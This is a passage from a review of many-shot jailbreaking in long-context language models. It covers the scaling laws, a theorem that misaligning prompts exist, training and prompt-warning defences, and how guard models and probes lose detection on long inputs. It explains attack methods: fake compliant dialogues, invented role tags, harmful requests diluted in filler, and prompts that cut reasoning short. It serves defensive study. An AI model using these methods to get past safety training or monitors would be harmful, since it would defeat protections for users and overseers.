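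The paper also gives a simplified account of where the power law might come from. Suppose a single attention head carries information from the examples to the final request by averaging over all of them. Every example shows the assistant complying, but each also has its own details, such as how to pick a lock. Averaging preserves the shared part, while the individual details tend to cancel out and shrink in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* examples. The model's behaviour therefore approaches its final state as a power law with an exponent of 1/2.

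If the attacker repeats one example, there are no individual parts to cancel. Only the influence of the marker at the start of the prompt fades. Its share of the attention shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so the exponent is 1. Real models have many heads and layers, and the team left it to later work to check whether either mechanism operates in them.

### Examples as evidence for an unsafe pattern

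A different explanation treats the examples as evidence. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start from the idea that a model has learned many patterns of text and has to work out which of them the current prompt follows. In the simplest case there are two, a safe assistant and an unsafe one. The model begins with a certain belief in each, called the prior, and updates it after every example by Bayes' rule. ("Belief" here is only a weight in a calculation.) The odds of the unsafe pattern after *n* examples are then

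odds after *n* examples = prior odds × *r*^*n*

where *r* is the factor by which one example favours the unsafe pattern.

Suppose the prior odds of the unsafe pattern are one in a million and each example multiplies them by 1.1. After 5 examples, the odds are 1.6 in a million, a change nobody would notice. After 100, they are about 1 in 70. After 145, they are even, and after 256, they are almost 40,000 to 1 in favour of the unsafe pattern. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the contrast that Anthropic saw between 5 examples and 256.

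In this account, safety training lowers the prior odds of the unsafe pattern but doesn't reduce them to zero. If a developer made the pattern another million times rarer, with prior odds of one in 10¹², the improvement would be huge by the standards of any short-prompt test. But an attacker would need only twice as many examples as before, 290, to reach even odds.

The full law also gives the probability of the harmful answer itself:

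*p* = (*w*₁*P*₁^(*kn*+1) + *w*₂*P*₂^(*kn*+1)) / (*w*₁*P*₁^(*kn*) + *w*₂*P*₂^(*kn*))

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the priors of the unsafe and safe patterns, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities of a harmful answer under each. *k* measures how efficiently the model learns from an example. If *P*₁ is 0.8 and *P*₂ is 0.01, an ideal reasoner would multiply the odds of the unsafe pattern by 80 with each harmful example and overcome a million-to-one prior within four examples. With *k* at about 0.022, the factor is only 1.1. As *n* grows, *p* climbs from about 0.01 to 0.8 and levels off there, because the unsafe pattern produces a harmful answer only 80% of the time.

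### How well the two laws fit

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models they trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Five random processes generated the sequences in equal proportions, so the true priors were equal, and fitting the law recovered roughly equal priors. The team then compared four laws by fitting each to a whole learning curve, and separately by fitting each to the first 5% of the curve and predicting the rest. Errors are relative to the average probability, so 0.05 means a typical error of 5%.

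| Law | Error on the whole curve | Error when predicting the last 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Logistic (an S-shaped curve) | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 |

All four laws fit a complete curve about equally well, but the Bayesian law is the best at predicting unseen parts of one. The bounded power law, a variant from Anil and colleagues' appendix, also levels off when there are very few examples, where the plain power law goes to infinity. It fit their data well but was the worst of the four at prediction. A law that closely fits the tested range may therefore still predict poorly for a longer context window.

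The choice between the laws is much less clear for real models. Arora and colleagues fitted the laws to seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights, using reasoning tests, personality questions and a many-shot attack based on HarmBench. Average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They acknowledge that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove that language models learn this way. They also left out the last tenth of every context window because many of the models deteriorated there, so neither law has been tested on these models at the lengths an attacker with the most examples would use.

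The most direct evidence on safety training comes from comparing Llama-3.1-8B before and after Meta turned it into an assistant. The chat version had a lower fitted prior for unsafe behaviour. But as the examples accumulated, the weight on the unsafe pattern still rose and levelled off at a high value, and the attack worked, even though Meta had included examples in its safety data to counter this attack. The result fits the claim that safety training changes the prior and little else, but it is from one small model, and the split between prior and knowledge comes from a fitted curve rather than from inspecting the model's parameters.

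### What each law predicts for a longer window

Both laws predict that a model that is safe with 30 examples may not be safe with 3,700, but their predictions differ for numbers of examples in between.

Under the power law, protection weakens gradually, with no sudden change at any length. In the example with *C* = 10, the figure in brackets rises from 15% at 256 examples to 43% at 3,700. A developer who plots the curve on logarithmic axes can see early where it is heading. In principle, a large enough increase in *C* can also compensate for any given extension.

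The Bayesian law predicts that a model will switch to the unsafe pattern after enough examples. If the prior odds of that pattern are one in a million and each example multiplies them by 1.1, its weight rises from 1% to 99% between about 97 and 193 examples. A developer who stopped testing at 90 would see almost nothing wrong. An attacker can multiply the odds by about 17 with the 30 examples that fill an 8,000-token window, and by about 10¹⁵³ with the 3,700 that fill a million-token window. No training will make the unsafe pattern rare enough to offset the larger increase. The developer would have to bring the factor per example close to 1, so that the model learns almost nothing about its own role from invented exchanges.

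These predictions are hard to tell apart in practice. If requests differ in their prior odds, each switches at a different point, and the average over many requests can look as gradual as a power law. A developer would need to look at individual requests to see the difference.

Anthropic points out that the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely is to limit the length of the context window. A model whose window is still short after safety training has this protection by accident, and extending the window removes it.

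### A proof that a misaligning prompt exists

A year before Anthropic's paper, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proved a similar result. Under certain assumptions, if training makes a behaviour rare but not impossible, some prompt will bring it out.

The theorem concerns a single behaviour, such as politeness. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and a model's score is the average over the sentences it would produce. The model is treated as a mixture of a badly behaved component with weight *w* and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − *w*. The proof needs three assumptions:

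1. The weight *w* is greater than zero, however small.
2. The bad component stays bad. Whatever the prompt, its average score never rises above some negative number γ.
3. The components remain distinguishable. In text that the bad component produces, each new sentence favours that component over the good one by an average log-ratio of more than β, however long the text already is.

Then, for any small ε, there is a prompt that pushes the whole model's score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

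(1/β) · (ln(1/*w*) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The prompt consists of text from the bad component. Each sentence raises that component's log-odds by at least β on average, until the component dominates the mixture. The Bayesian law describes the same process with examples instead of sentences. In both cases, the prompt length needed grows only with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity.

Wolf and colleagues used Llama models to estimate the quantities in the formula, and found values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/*w*) and 5 to 20 for β. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives one to seven sentences. The chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights did lose its agreeable personality after about three sentences of suitable text.

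That is far fewer than the hundreds of exchanges in a many-shot attack, but the experiments measured something different. There is no known way to extract the bad component from a real model, so the team used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in, and the prompts came from that copy. The experiments also tested traits such as disagreeableness, which may be easier to elicit from a model than instructions for building a weapon.

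How well the theorem applies to real models depends mostly on the third assumption. A chat model might treat invented exchanges as text the user wrote. It could then predict quite accurately how they continue, including the bad answers, and still refuse on its own turn. In that case the examples would be no evidence against the well-behaved component, β would be close to zero, and the theorem would not apply. So the proof doesn't rule out a model that resists prompts of any length, but it does show that making bad behaviour rarer is not enough to produce one.

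Safety training may even make a model more vulnerable to bad examples in a prompt. The estimated β was about five times higher in the chat model than in the pretrained model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour less probable but also more distinct, and therefore easier to trigger with the right prompt. They left this for others to test.

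A second theorem in the paper helps explain why invented dialogues are so effective. In a real conversation, a model's early refusals become part of the context and strengthen the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to add more text to overcome them. In a many-shot prompt, the attacker also writes the assistant's lines, so there are no refusals to overcome.

### When the content of the examples hardly matters

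The results of Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* fit neither law well. They tested Llama and Qwen models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that length mattered more than the content of the examples. Harmless exchanges and even meaningless text often worked as well as harmful exchanges.

On the Bayesian account, an exchange in which an assistant politely answers a harmless question should do little to favour the unsafe pattern, and meaningless text should do nothing. Under the power law, the success rate can only rise with the number of examples, but in these experiments it often peaked at around 1,000 tokens or fewer, fell, and rose again near the end of the context window.

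Processes other than in-context learning may also have contributed. Dilution could weaken refusals regardless of what the added text contains, and the late rise occurred in the part of the window that Arora and colleagues excluded because models perform worse there. The main experiments also began each prompt with an instruction that encouraged misbehaviour, and with a safe instruction the models mostly resisted until the late rise. The team counted successful attacks, which can change differently from average log-probabilities.

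In the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, harmful examples were far more effective than harmless ones, as both laws predict. The reversal appeared only in the chat version. Perhaps safety training had made that version resist long lists of harmful exchanges but not long inputs in general. If so, a developer who trains an extended model only against the known form of the attack could leave it vulnerable to a simpler one.

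### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and there appear to be no published many-shot curves for any model released in 2026. Developers do report on jailbreaks more generally. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a section on them, and Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* presents results from red-team attacks aimed at general harmful behaviours. But an overall jailbreak score can't replace the curve, because two models with the same score on ordinary prompts could differ widely in how fast their protection falls with each added example.

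Robustness also varies a great deal with the subject of the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that jailbreaking a model takes about five hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects on the same model. The speaker attributes the gap to the effort companies have put into preventing a few kinds of misuse. A many-shot test limited to those subjects could therefore greatly overstate a model's resistance to requests about fraud or harassment.

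## Whether more training stops the many-example effect

More safety training could raise the starting level of the many-shot curve, lower its slope, or both. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher starting level could be enough while a model's context window stays limited, because the attacker may run out of space before the attack works.

Extending the window gives an attacker room for more examples. For safety training to hold at every length, it would have to bring the curve's slope close to zero or raise the lowest value the curve can reach.

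### Anthropic's training tests

Anil and colleagues first tested whether more of the usual training would help. They measured the curve at several points during supervised fine-tuning, using examples that lead the assistant to insult the user, and during reinforcement learning, using both insults and requests for help with deception. Both kinds of training raised the curve's starting level without lowering its slope.

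Most of the rise in the starting level seems to be a real improvement. Part of it might have appeared only because reinforcement learning can concentrate a model's probability more sharply on its most likely wordings, which makes any other exact answer look rarer without making the model safer. The team tried to undo this effect by rescaling the probabilities, and the correction was small compared with the rise.

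The team then trained the model directly against the attack. Each training prompt contained 1 to 10 examples followed by a final question. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, but the target reply was always harmless. Supervised fine-tuning on these prompts ran to about a billion tokens. The team then tested the model with up to 30 examples, three times the maximum used in training.

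On prompts with harmful example answers, the starting level rose steadily during training while the slope hardly changed. This means training changed the model's default behavior but had little effect on how it reacted to harmful examples. On prompts with harmless example answers, the slope fell to zero because the model had already learned to give such answers, so seeing more of them made no difference.

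Targeted reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model gave much the same result. The team replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts of up to 10 examples, and a preference model penalised harmful replies. The starting level rose again but the slope did not change, even when many-shot prompts made up half of the training mix.

Short prompts may have been a poor choice for this second method, which can only penalise harmful replies that the model writes. The finished Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies to at most 1.2% of requests in each of four categories when prompts contained 8 examples, but to between 39% and 73% when they contained 205. The model in the training experiment had not yet been through reinforcement learning and probably gave harmful replies more readily, but longer prompts would still have produced more of them to penalise.

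Anil and colleagues conclude that none of these methods gives lasting protection. They leave open whether a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning could, but they expect it would be hard to do without making the model worse in other ways.

### Why the slope might resist training

In the Bayesian account, the result occurs because training makes the unsafe pattern rarer without erasing the model's knowledge of it. Arora and colleagues tested this by taking their small models, which had learned five artificial processes in equal proportions, and fine-tuning them on sequences from only one. The fitted prior for that process jumped after a certain amount of training, and larger models needed more training to reach the jump. DPO went further and changed the models' knowledge of all five processes, including the one it was meant to favour.

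Arora and colleagues suggest that chat training may mainly affect the prior because it uses much less computing power than pretraining. If so, much heavier safety training might change the slope as well. The DPO result is a reason for caution, since the same training damaged knowledge the models should have kept.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, measured how harmful examples change a model's internal activity. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples, recorded the activity at the last token, and compared it with the activity for harmful and harmless requests given alone. After one example, the activity still resembled that of harmful requests, and the models refused. With more examples it moved steadily toward that of harmless requests,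 and after 16 it was entirely within the harmless group.

Chen and colleagues argue that a prompt full of bad examples works like a temporary round of harmful fine-tuning. Under a first-order approximation, reading the examples shifts the model's activity in the same direction as training on them would. The approximation is less convincing about the size of the shift, because it averages over the examples rather than adding them up. It therefore doesn't by itself explain why more examples cause a larger shift.

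If this picture is roughly right, safety training that only raises the starting level places the request deeper among the harmful ones, so the attacker needs more examples to move it out. To lower the slope, training would have to make each example move the request less.

### A flatter slope in a small Llama model

Ackerman and Panickssery (a co-author of Anthropic's paper) report that fairly light training can stop the many-example effect. They fine-tuned every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one pass over about 4,000 examples, at a very low learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

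The many-shot prompts in this training set were much longer than Anthropic's. They contained 8 to 65 examples of an assistant insulting the user, or 8 to 49 examples of it answering harmful questions. Each prompt ended with an appropriate reply, and the model trained only on that reply. The rest of the training set consisted of ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, which Ackerman and Panickssery included to preserve the model's conversational skill and in-context learning.

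They also tested a defence that the operator of a chat service can apply before input reaches the model. Chat models use special markers, called role tags, to show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. If the operator strips these tags from user input, an attacker has to invent substitutes, which makes the fake exchanges look less like the model's own past replies. Half of the many-shot training prompts used such invented tags.

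The table shows how often, on average, two judge models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, rated the replies appropriate. The prompts contained 48 examples, except those for the third set of harmful questions, which contained 28.

| Test | Original model | Original model, tags removed | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model, tags removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 (used in training) | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
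| Harmful questions, set 2 (new) | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 (new) | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insults (used in training) | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

For the two sources used in training, the tests used questions the model had not seen. Removing the tags stopped nearly all harmful answers but not the insults, while fine-tuning worked on all four tests.

The slope also improved after fine-tuning, becoming flat or slightly positive on three of the four tests. A positive slope means that adding examples made the bad answer less likely. On the first set of harmful questions, adding examples still weakened the protection, but at about half the rate that Ackerman and Panickssery measured with tag removal alone.

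Fine-tuning did not make the model more cautious in general. On 200 harmless requests that look harmful, the fine-tuned model refused significantly less often than the original, and it still refused as many of 200 truly harmful ones. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, which was not significantly different from the original's 7.85. In long harmless conversations, however, judges shown both models' replies preferred the original's by more than two to one. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to style, since the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists.

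### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery tested their Llama model at almost exactly the lengths it had trained on, while Anthropic tested at up to three times its training length. The Llama result therefore shows that a model trained on prompts with about 48 bad examples can learn to withstand that many, but it provides much less evidence about prompts with 480.

But training length can't be the whole explanation. On the logarithmic scale that defines the slope, the range from 1 to 10 examples is about two-thirds of the range from 1 to 30. If Anthropic's training had flattened the curve at the lengths it covered, the curve would have been flat for most of its length and then bent downwards, but Anil and colleagues report no such bend.

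Ackerman and Panickssery think that the invented role tags made the difference. They write that without prompts containing these tags, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Perhaps varied tags teach the model to recognise the attack itself rather than to distrust one particular format. But the two projects also used very different models, and their training data differed in several other ways, so only an experiment that varies one factor at a time could show which difference mattered.

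The benefit of removing tags may depend on the size of the model. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small Llama model resisted attacks with invented tags partly because it could not follow the tags. Anil and colleagues found that stronger models can follow them. When they replaced the usual tags with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange", the model's internal activity at the new words became much like its activity at the genuine user and assistant tags within a few exchanges. This happened even when the conversation began with the assistant's turn, which the model would never have seen in training.

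Ackerman and Panickssery also understate the model's context window in the Llama study. They give it as 8,192 tokens, which was the limit of the original Llama 3, but Llama 3.1 accepts 128K. They project that on the first set of harmful questions the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, and describe this as about four times more than the model can take in. It is only a quarter of the actual window, so they could have tested the projection directly.

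The projection is very uncertain. The published line starts at 0.10 and appears to fall by 0.011 each time the number of examples doubles. Failures begin when the line reaches about zero, which would happen at about 550 examples rather than 256. Given the stated margin of error on the slope, ±0.002, the number could be anywhere from 200 to 2,200. At 125 tokens per example, the 128K window holds about 1,000 examples, so the model probably fails within its real window on this test. On the other three tests the line never reaches zero, but it is based on no more than 48 examples.

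### What Meta reported for Llama 3

Meta had already trained Llama 3 against this attack. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the fine-tuning data included examples of safe behaviour after demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. Meta reports that this greatly reduced the rate of unsafe replies and effectively neutralised attacks that used up to 256 examples. This training had little or no effect on false refusals or on most measures of helpfulness.

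This would be the best published result for training as a defence, but other researchers have broken finished Llama 3.1 chat models with many examples. Ackerman and Panickssery tested one before any tuning of their own, and it answered 45% of one set of harmful questions after 48 examples. Arora and colleagues also broke the 8-billion-weight version with many examples. Meta's test may have been easier because its final request was unrelated to the examples before it, and Anthropic found that mismatched examples usually work less well than matching ones. Meta also compares only its 405-billion-weight model with other companies' systems, and that model may have learned the defence better than the small one.

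In those comparisons, the large Llama model gave fewer unsafe replies and fewer false refusals than one unnamed competitor, both on many-shot prompts and on questions about long documents. It was much safer than a second competitor but refused more harmless requests. Meta gives overall rates of unsafe replies and does not fit a slope, so its result can't be used to predict what would happen with 3,700 examples after someone extends the window to a million tokens.

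### Training against the attack before an extension

If a developer finishes safety training before extending the context window, any many-shot prompts in the training must fit in the old window. Extending the window from 8,192 tokens to a million makes room for 128 times as many examples of the same length. Anthropic's training failed to flatten the slope at three times the number of examples it covered, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that their training would fail at about five times the number it covered. Nobody has published a test of whether a slope that is flat at 48 examples is still flat at 6,000.

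Using very short examples may not get round this limit. A developer could fit about 400 yes-or-no questions of 20 tokens each into 8,192 tokens, but the number of examples may not be what matters. Kim and colleagues filled the same 128K window with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful exchanges and found that the attack's success followed the length of the prompt much more closely than the number of examples. A model trained on 400 short examples would still have no practice with long inputs, or with the harmless exchanges that also weakened the Llama models.

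The extension could also undo the defence. Continued pretraining for the UltraLong models used a learning rate 30 times as high as Ackerman and Panickssery's, and the much larger updates might reverse the change that the earlier training made. A developer would have to measure the slope again after the extension, even over the range where it was flat before.

Repeating the many-shot training afterwards is the more promising plan. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that adding longer attacks to the training set might fix a failure at longer lengths, and their method needed only one H100 chip at a time. Prompts of 128K tokens would take far more compute per example, but the data are not hard to make. *LongSafety*, the training set from Huang and colleagues, already contains prompts with up to 200 bad dialogues. A company that extends someone else's model can do this training without the original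 safety data.

In the first version of their paper, Anil and colleagues describe their own product's longer context window as "a seemingly innocuous update to a production model" that enabled attacks its developers had not foreseen.

### Longer reasoning before the answer

Another possibility is to let the model reason for longer before it replies, without changing its weights. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, using o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models that had not been trained against the attacks in the study.

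In the main many-shot experiment, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker filled that space with worked examples that all gave the same kind of wrong answer: 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but the success rate for any given attack length fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

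A little reasoning sometimes left the model more vulnerable to the attack than almost none. When the examples gave the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at the lowest reasoning setting, apparently because the model did not reason enough to follow the pattern. The attack succeeded more often with some reasoning, then less often as reasoning increased further.

The results for harmful requests were less clear. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time with the standard wording, and up to 25% of the time when the team rephrased the requests in the past tense, as if asking about history. More reasoning did not obviously help with the rephrased requests. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the test, because it is often debatable whether a general answer to a question about the past breaks the rules. That may be true, but real requests are often ambiguous too.

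The maths experiment also gave the model an advantage it would not have in an ordinary jailbreak, because the instructions specified exactly which text to ignore. In a many-shot jailbreak the attacker is the user, and no instruction marks the examples as untrustworthy, so the model has to infer that they are not a guide to its own behaviour. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that extra reasoning helps a model apply rules it has already learned, and that the model must first be able to distinguish instructions from other text.

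Attackers can also add a prompt designed to cut the model's reasoning short. When the team added one to an attack with 64 examples, o1-mini was much more vulnerable than o1-preview. A company could at least detect this attack, because the model would reason for an unusually short time.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds the most protection to models that are already robust. It proposes that reasoning helps more when the components of an attack are closer to the model's training data. If a model's safety training ended at 8,000 tokens, an attack of several hundred thousand tokens is far outside that training, so longer reasoning would help least where the developer most needs it. This idea needs testing on extended models. The improvement that Fu, Shahgir and colleagues saw in GPT-oss-120b at 64,000 tokens suggests that reasoning can still help on fairly long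 inputs.

### Learning from good examples but not bad ones

A model that learned nothing from examples in its prompt would have a slope of zero, but it would also lose much of the benefit of a long window. Training that flattens the slope therefore has to preserve useful in-context learning.

Ackerman and Panickssery tested this with a task that a model can learn only from the prompt. Each example gave a string of 16 ones and zeros, followed by the words "evens" and "odds" in a matching order, with no instructions. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original with anything from 1 to 64 examples. Its training had included number puzzles in a similar format, so the test was fairly favorable to it. Those puzzles appeared inside the user's message, as the attacks with invented tags did, so the model couldn't resist the attacks just by ignoring every list of examples from a user and had to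 take account of what the examples contained.

Ackerman and Panickssery also found a stronger defence but decided against it. In one experiment, they trained the model on the fake assistant's bad replies in the prompt as well as on the good reply at the end, to sharpen the model's distinction between someone else's text and its own. This flattened the slope remarkably well, and the tests of the model's replies also looked good. But the method trained the model to predict harmful answers, and they judged that there was too high a risk it would also learn to give them.

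Harder cases lie between number puzzles and attacks. A moderator might paste in 300 labelled abusive messages and ask the model to label the next. A novelist might supply 50 pages of a cruel character's dialogue and ask for another scene. In both cases the model should learn from text that looks very like a many-shot jailbreak, picking up the labelling rule or the character's voice without becoming abusive itself. A model with a flat slope on insults might handle these requests well or refuse them, and neither the parity task nor the over-refusal test would show which.

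## Safeguards outside the model and how they behave on long inputs

If training can't make an extended model safe at every length, a developer can add safeguards outside the model instead. The company that runs a chat service can limit how much text users send, add its own text to theirs, shorten long inputs before the model reads them, and use other models to check the input and the reply. It can also remove role tags. None of these measures requires the model's original safety data.

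### Limiting the window

A company can limit how much of the context window some or all users may fill. The limit blocks any attack that needs a longer input, including attacks nobody has invented yet, and it costs nothing to run. Anil and colleagues looked for other defences because a limit also takes away the benefits of long inputs, which are the reason for extending the window.

A limit on input length also has to be very low to stop every many-shot jailbreak. Brief yes-or-no examples worked even in Llama 2's short context window, so going back to the window a model had before extension would not always be enough.

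In February 2023, Microsoft capped chats with its new Bing chatbot at five turns after long conversations had produced hostile and bizarre replies. It began raising the cap within days because users wanted longer conversations. A cap on turns helps when safety degrades over a conversation, but it doesn't prevent many-shot jailbreaks, which need only one message.

A company could instead allow the longest inputs only for selected customers, as Anthropic did with its million-token beta. This would not help a trusted customer whose ordinary long documents weaken the model's refusals.

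### Adding warnings to the prompt

In their test with 205 examples, Anil and colleagues put written warnings about jailbreaks before and after a prompt that asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception, which cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Putting demonstrations of refusals in front of the prompt reduced the rate only to 54%.

Position may explain part of the difference. The refusals came before all 205 of the attacker's examples, far from the final request, while one of the warnings came right after the request. The refusals were also only more examples, set against 205 of the opposite kind. A warning states what the examples are for, much as the instructions in OpenAI's maths experiment stated which text to ignore.

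Warnings add very few tokens, but Anil and colleagues left the side effects to later work. A model that has just read a warning about jailbreaks might refuse to help a moderator who pastes in 300 labelled abusive messages. The 2% success rate also comes from one kind of request and one model from 2023. It was measured at only one length, so we can't tell whether the warnings lowered the slope of the many-shot curve or only raised its starting level. If they only raised the level, an attack using the 3,700 examples that fit in a million tokens might still succeed.

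A company could reduce the side effects by adding warnings only to suspicious prompts. In its summary, Anthropic describes its more successful methods as classifying and modifying prompts before the model receives them. The warning would then depend on the classifier recognising an attack in a very long input.

### Guard models miss harmful passages in long text

*LongGuard* tested 13 open guard models on this task. Its main test places each short safe or unsafe text from 17 existing benchmarks in harmless Wikipedia text, making inputs of 256 to 32,768 words (roughly 44,000 tokens). The table lists some of the models and the share of unsafe inputs each one flagged. The averages cover all 13 models, using the strict setting for the two that also have a lenient one.

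| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 88% | 80% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 26% | 15% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% |
| Average of 13 | 76% | 45% | 25% |

A company that chose WildGuard over Llama Guard 3 because of its results on short text would have almost no protection on the longest inputs. The models' accuracy on safe inputs barely changed on average, so a company that monitored only false alarms would not notice the problem.

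To find out how much of the loss comes from dilution, the team also filled entire inputs with copies of the same unsafe text. Detection still fell, from 85% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768. This 18-point drop is about a third of the 51-point drop with harmless filler, so dilution seems to cause most of the loss, but not all. The rest may occur because the inputs exceed the guard models' context windows or because the models handle distant positions badly. An extended chat model may therefore need an extended guard model, which raises the same questions about training.

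In six of the guard models, the team measured the share of attention that went to the unsafe text when the model gave its verdict. That share fell by a factor of three to five as the input grew 128-fold. The models evidently gave the unsafe text far more weight than its length would suggest, but not enough to offset the longer input. The margin by which they favored the verdict "unsafe" over "safe" shrank along with the attention.

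In another test on inputs of 8,000 words or more, the team let these six models attend only to the unsafe text and the guard's instructions, and detection rose from 48% to 70%. When the models could attend to an equal amount of harmless filler instead of the unsafe text, they still answered "unsafe" 24% of the time. Some apparent detections on long inputs may therefore be false alarms that happened to fall on inputs containing harmful text.

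Harmful text was hardest to detect in the middle of an input. It was slightly easier to detect among filler on the same subject than among random filler. In Liu's experiments, by contrast, similar statements made recall much harder, probably because they included competing answers to the question, while the Wikipedia filler contained nothing else for a guard model to flag.

### Checking long inputs in pieces

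The simplest remedy in *LongGuard* splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each one separately, and flags the whole input if any piece looks unsafe. A second remedy sharpens attention in the few parts of the guard model that respond most to unsafe text. This requires access to the model's internals, while splitting the input works with any guard model. Neither remedy requires new training, and the researchers chose the settings for each model according to input length.

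Across five benchmarks and six guard models, cutting raised the average score from 62 to 84, and sharpening raised it from 62 to 74. The score is the detection rate on the two benchmarks with only unsafe inputs, and a measure that also penalises false alarms on the other three. At the longest length, cutting required almost three times as much processing as a single check, and sharpening less than twice as much.

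Cutting the input raised average detection of many-shot jailbreaks from 74% to 100%. Without cutting, one guard model, YuFeng-XGuard, caught only 11% of them, mostly because the examples in the prompt led it to stray from the required verdict format. An attack that uses in-context learning can thus work against the guard as well as the chat model.

Many-shot prompts are the easiest case for cutting the input into pieces, because nearly every piece contains something harmful. When an attack hid one harmful instruction in harmless text, cutting the input raised detection only from 65% to 81%. The method is also poorly suited to requests like those in Fu, Shahgir and colleagues' experiment, where the harmful aim appears only when the model combines several passages.

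False alarms are the main drawback. On the Wikipedia test, the share of safe inputs that the six models flagged rose from 17% to 29% with cutting and to 22% with sharpening. These benchmarks include many harmless texts that look harmful, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. Cutting an input into more pieces creates more chances to flag it by mistake. With pieces fixed at 512 words, false alarms rose from 14% on the shortest inputs to 35% on the longest, and with pieces of 64 words they rose from 22% to 75%.

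A million tokens would make about 1,500 pieces of 512 words. If mistakes were independent, a guard model could raise at most one false alarm per 146,000 or so pieces to flag no more than 1% of harmless inputs of that length. The real requirement is less strict because mistakes cluster in the same inputs, but these guard models are still far from meeting it.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested the smallest possible pieces by giving their models single sentences. On a set of Wikipedia comments, Llama-3-8B caught 98% of the toxic sentences this way, but 72% of the sentences it flagged were harmless. Given lists of sentences, the models did best when about a quarter of the text was harmful, but a harmful request in a long document usually makes up only a tiny fraction of the text.

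### The classifiers that large developers use

Anthropic and Google have published descriptions of their own systems, which perform much better on ordinary traffic than the open guard models do on benchmarks. Anthropic's first version used separate classifiers for the input and the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 from the company's chat service, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

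*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the original Constitutional Classifiers. Attackers had got past the original by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having the model reply in a code that made sense only alongside the input. The new system therefore evaluates the reply together with the input. To save money, it first checks every conversation with a probe, a very small classifier applied to the chat model's internal activity. Only conversations that the probe flags as suspicious go on to a larger classifier.

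The new system flagged 0.05% of conversations in production traffic. It uses a fortieth as much compute as an earlier design that ran a full classifier on everything. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attacker found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Neither the false-alarm rate nor the hours of attack measures how detection changes with input length. Checking replies should help on long inputs, because a reply may be only 500 words even when the input has a million tokens. But dilution may be a problem again if the classifier has to read the whole input to understand the reply.

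Google DeepMind did test for length. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. The simplest kind of probe gives each token a score and averages them:

probe score = (1/*n*) · Σ (score of each token)

Suppose the probe scores each token of a harmful 100-token passage 8 and each harmless token −1, and raises an alarm when the average score is above zero. The average falls below zero once the input has more than 800 harmless tokens. With 100,000 harmless tokens, it is about −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for an input with no harmful passage.

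Kramár and colleagues replaced this overall average. One new design uses the highest token score, and another averages scores over stretches of about ten tokens and uses the highest average. In the example, the second design gives a score of 8 however much harmless text surrounds the passage. These designs worked better on long inputs even though the probes had trained only on short ones. Training on long inputs gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much.

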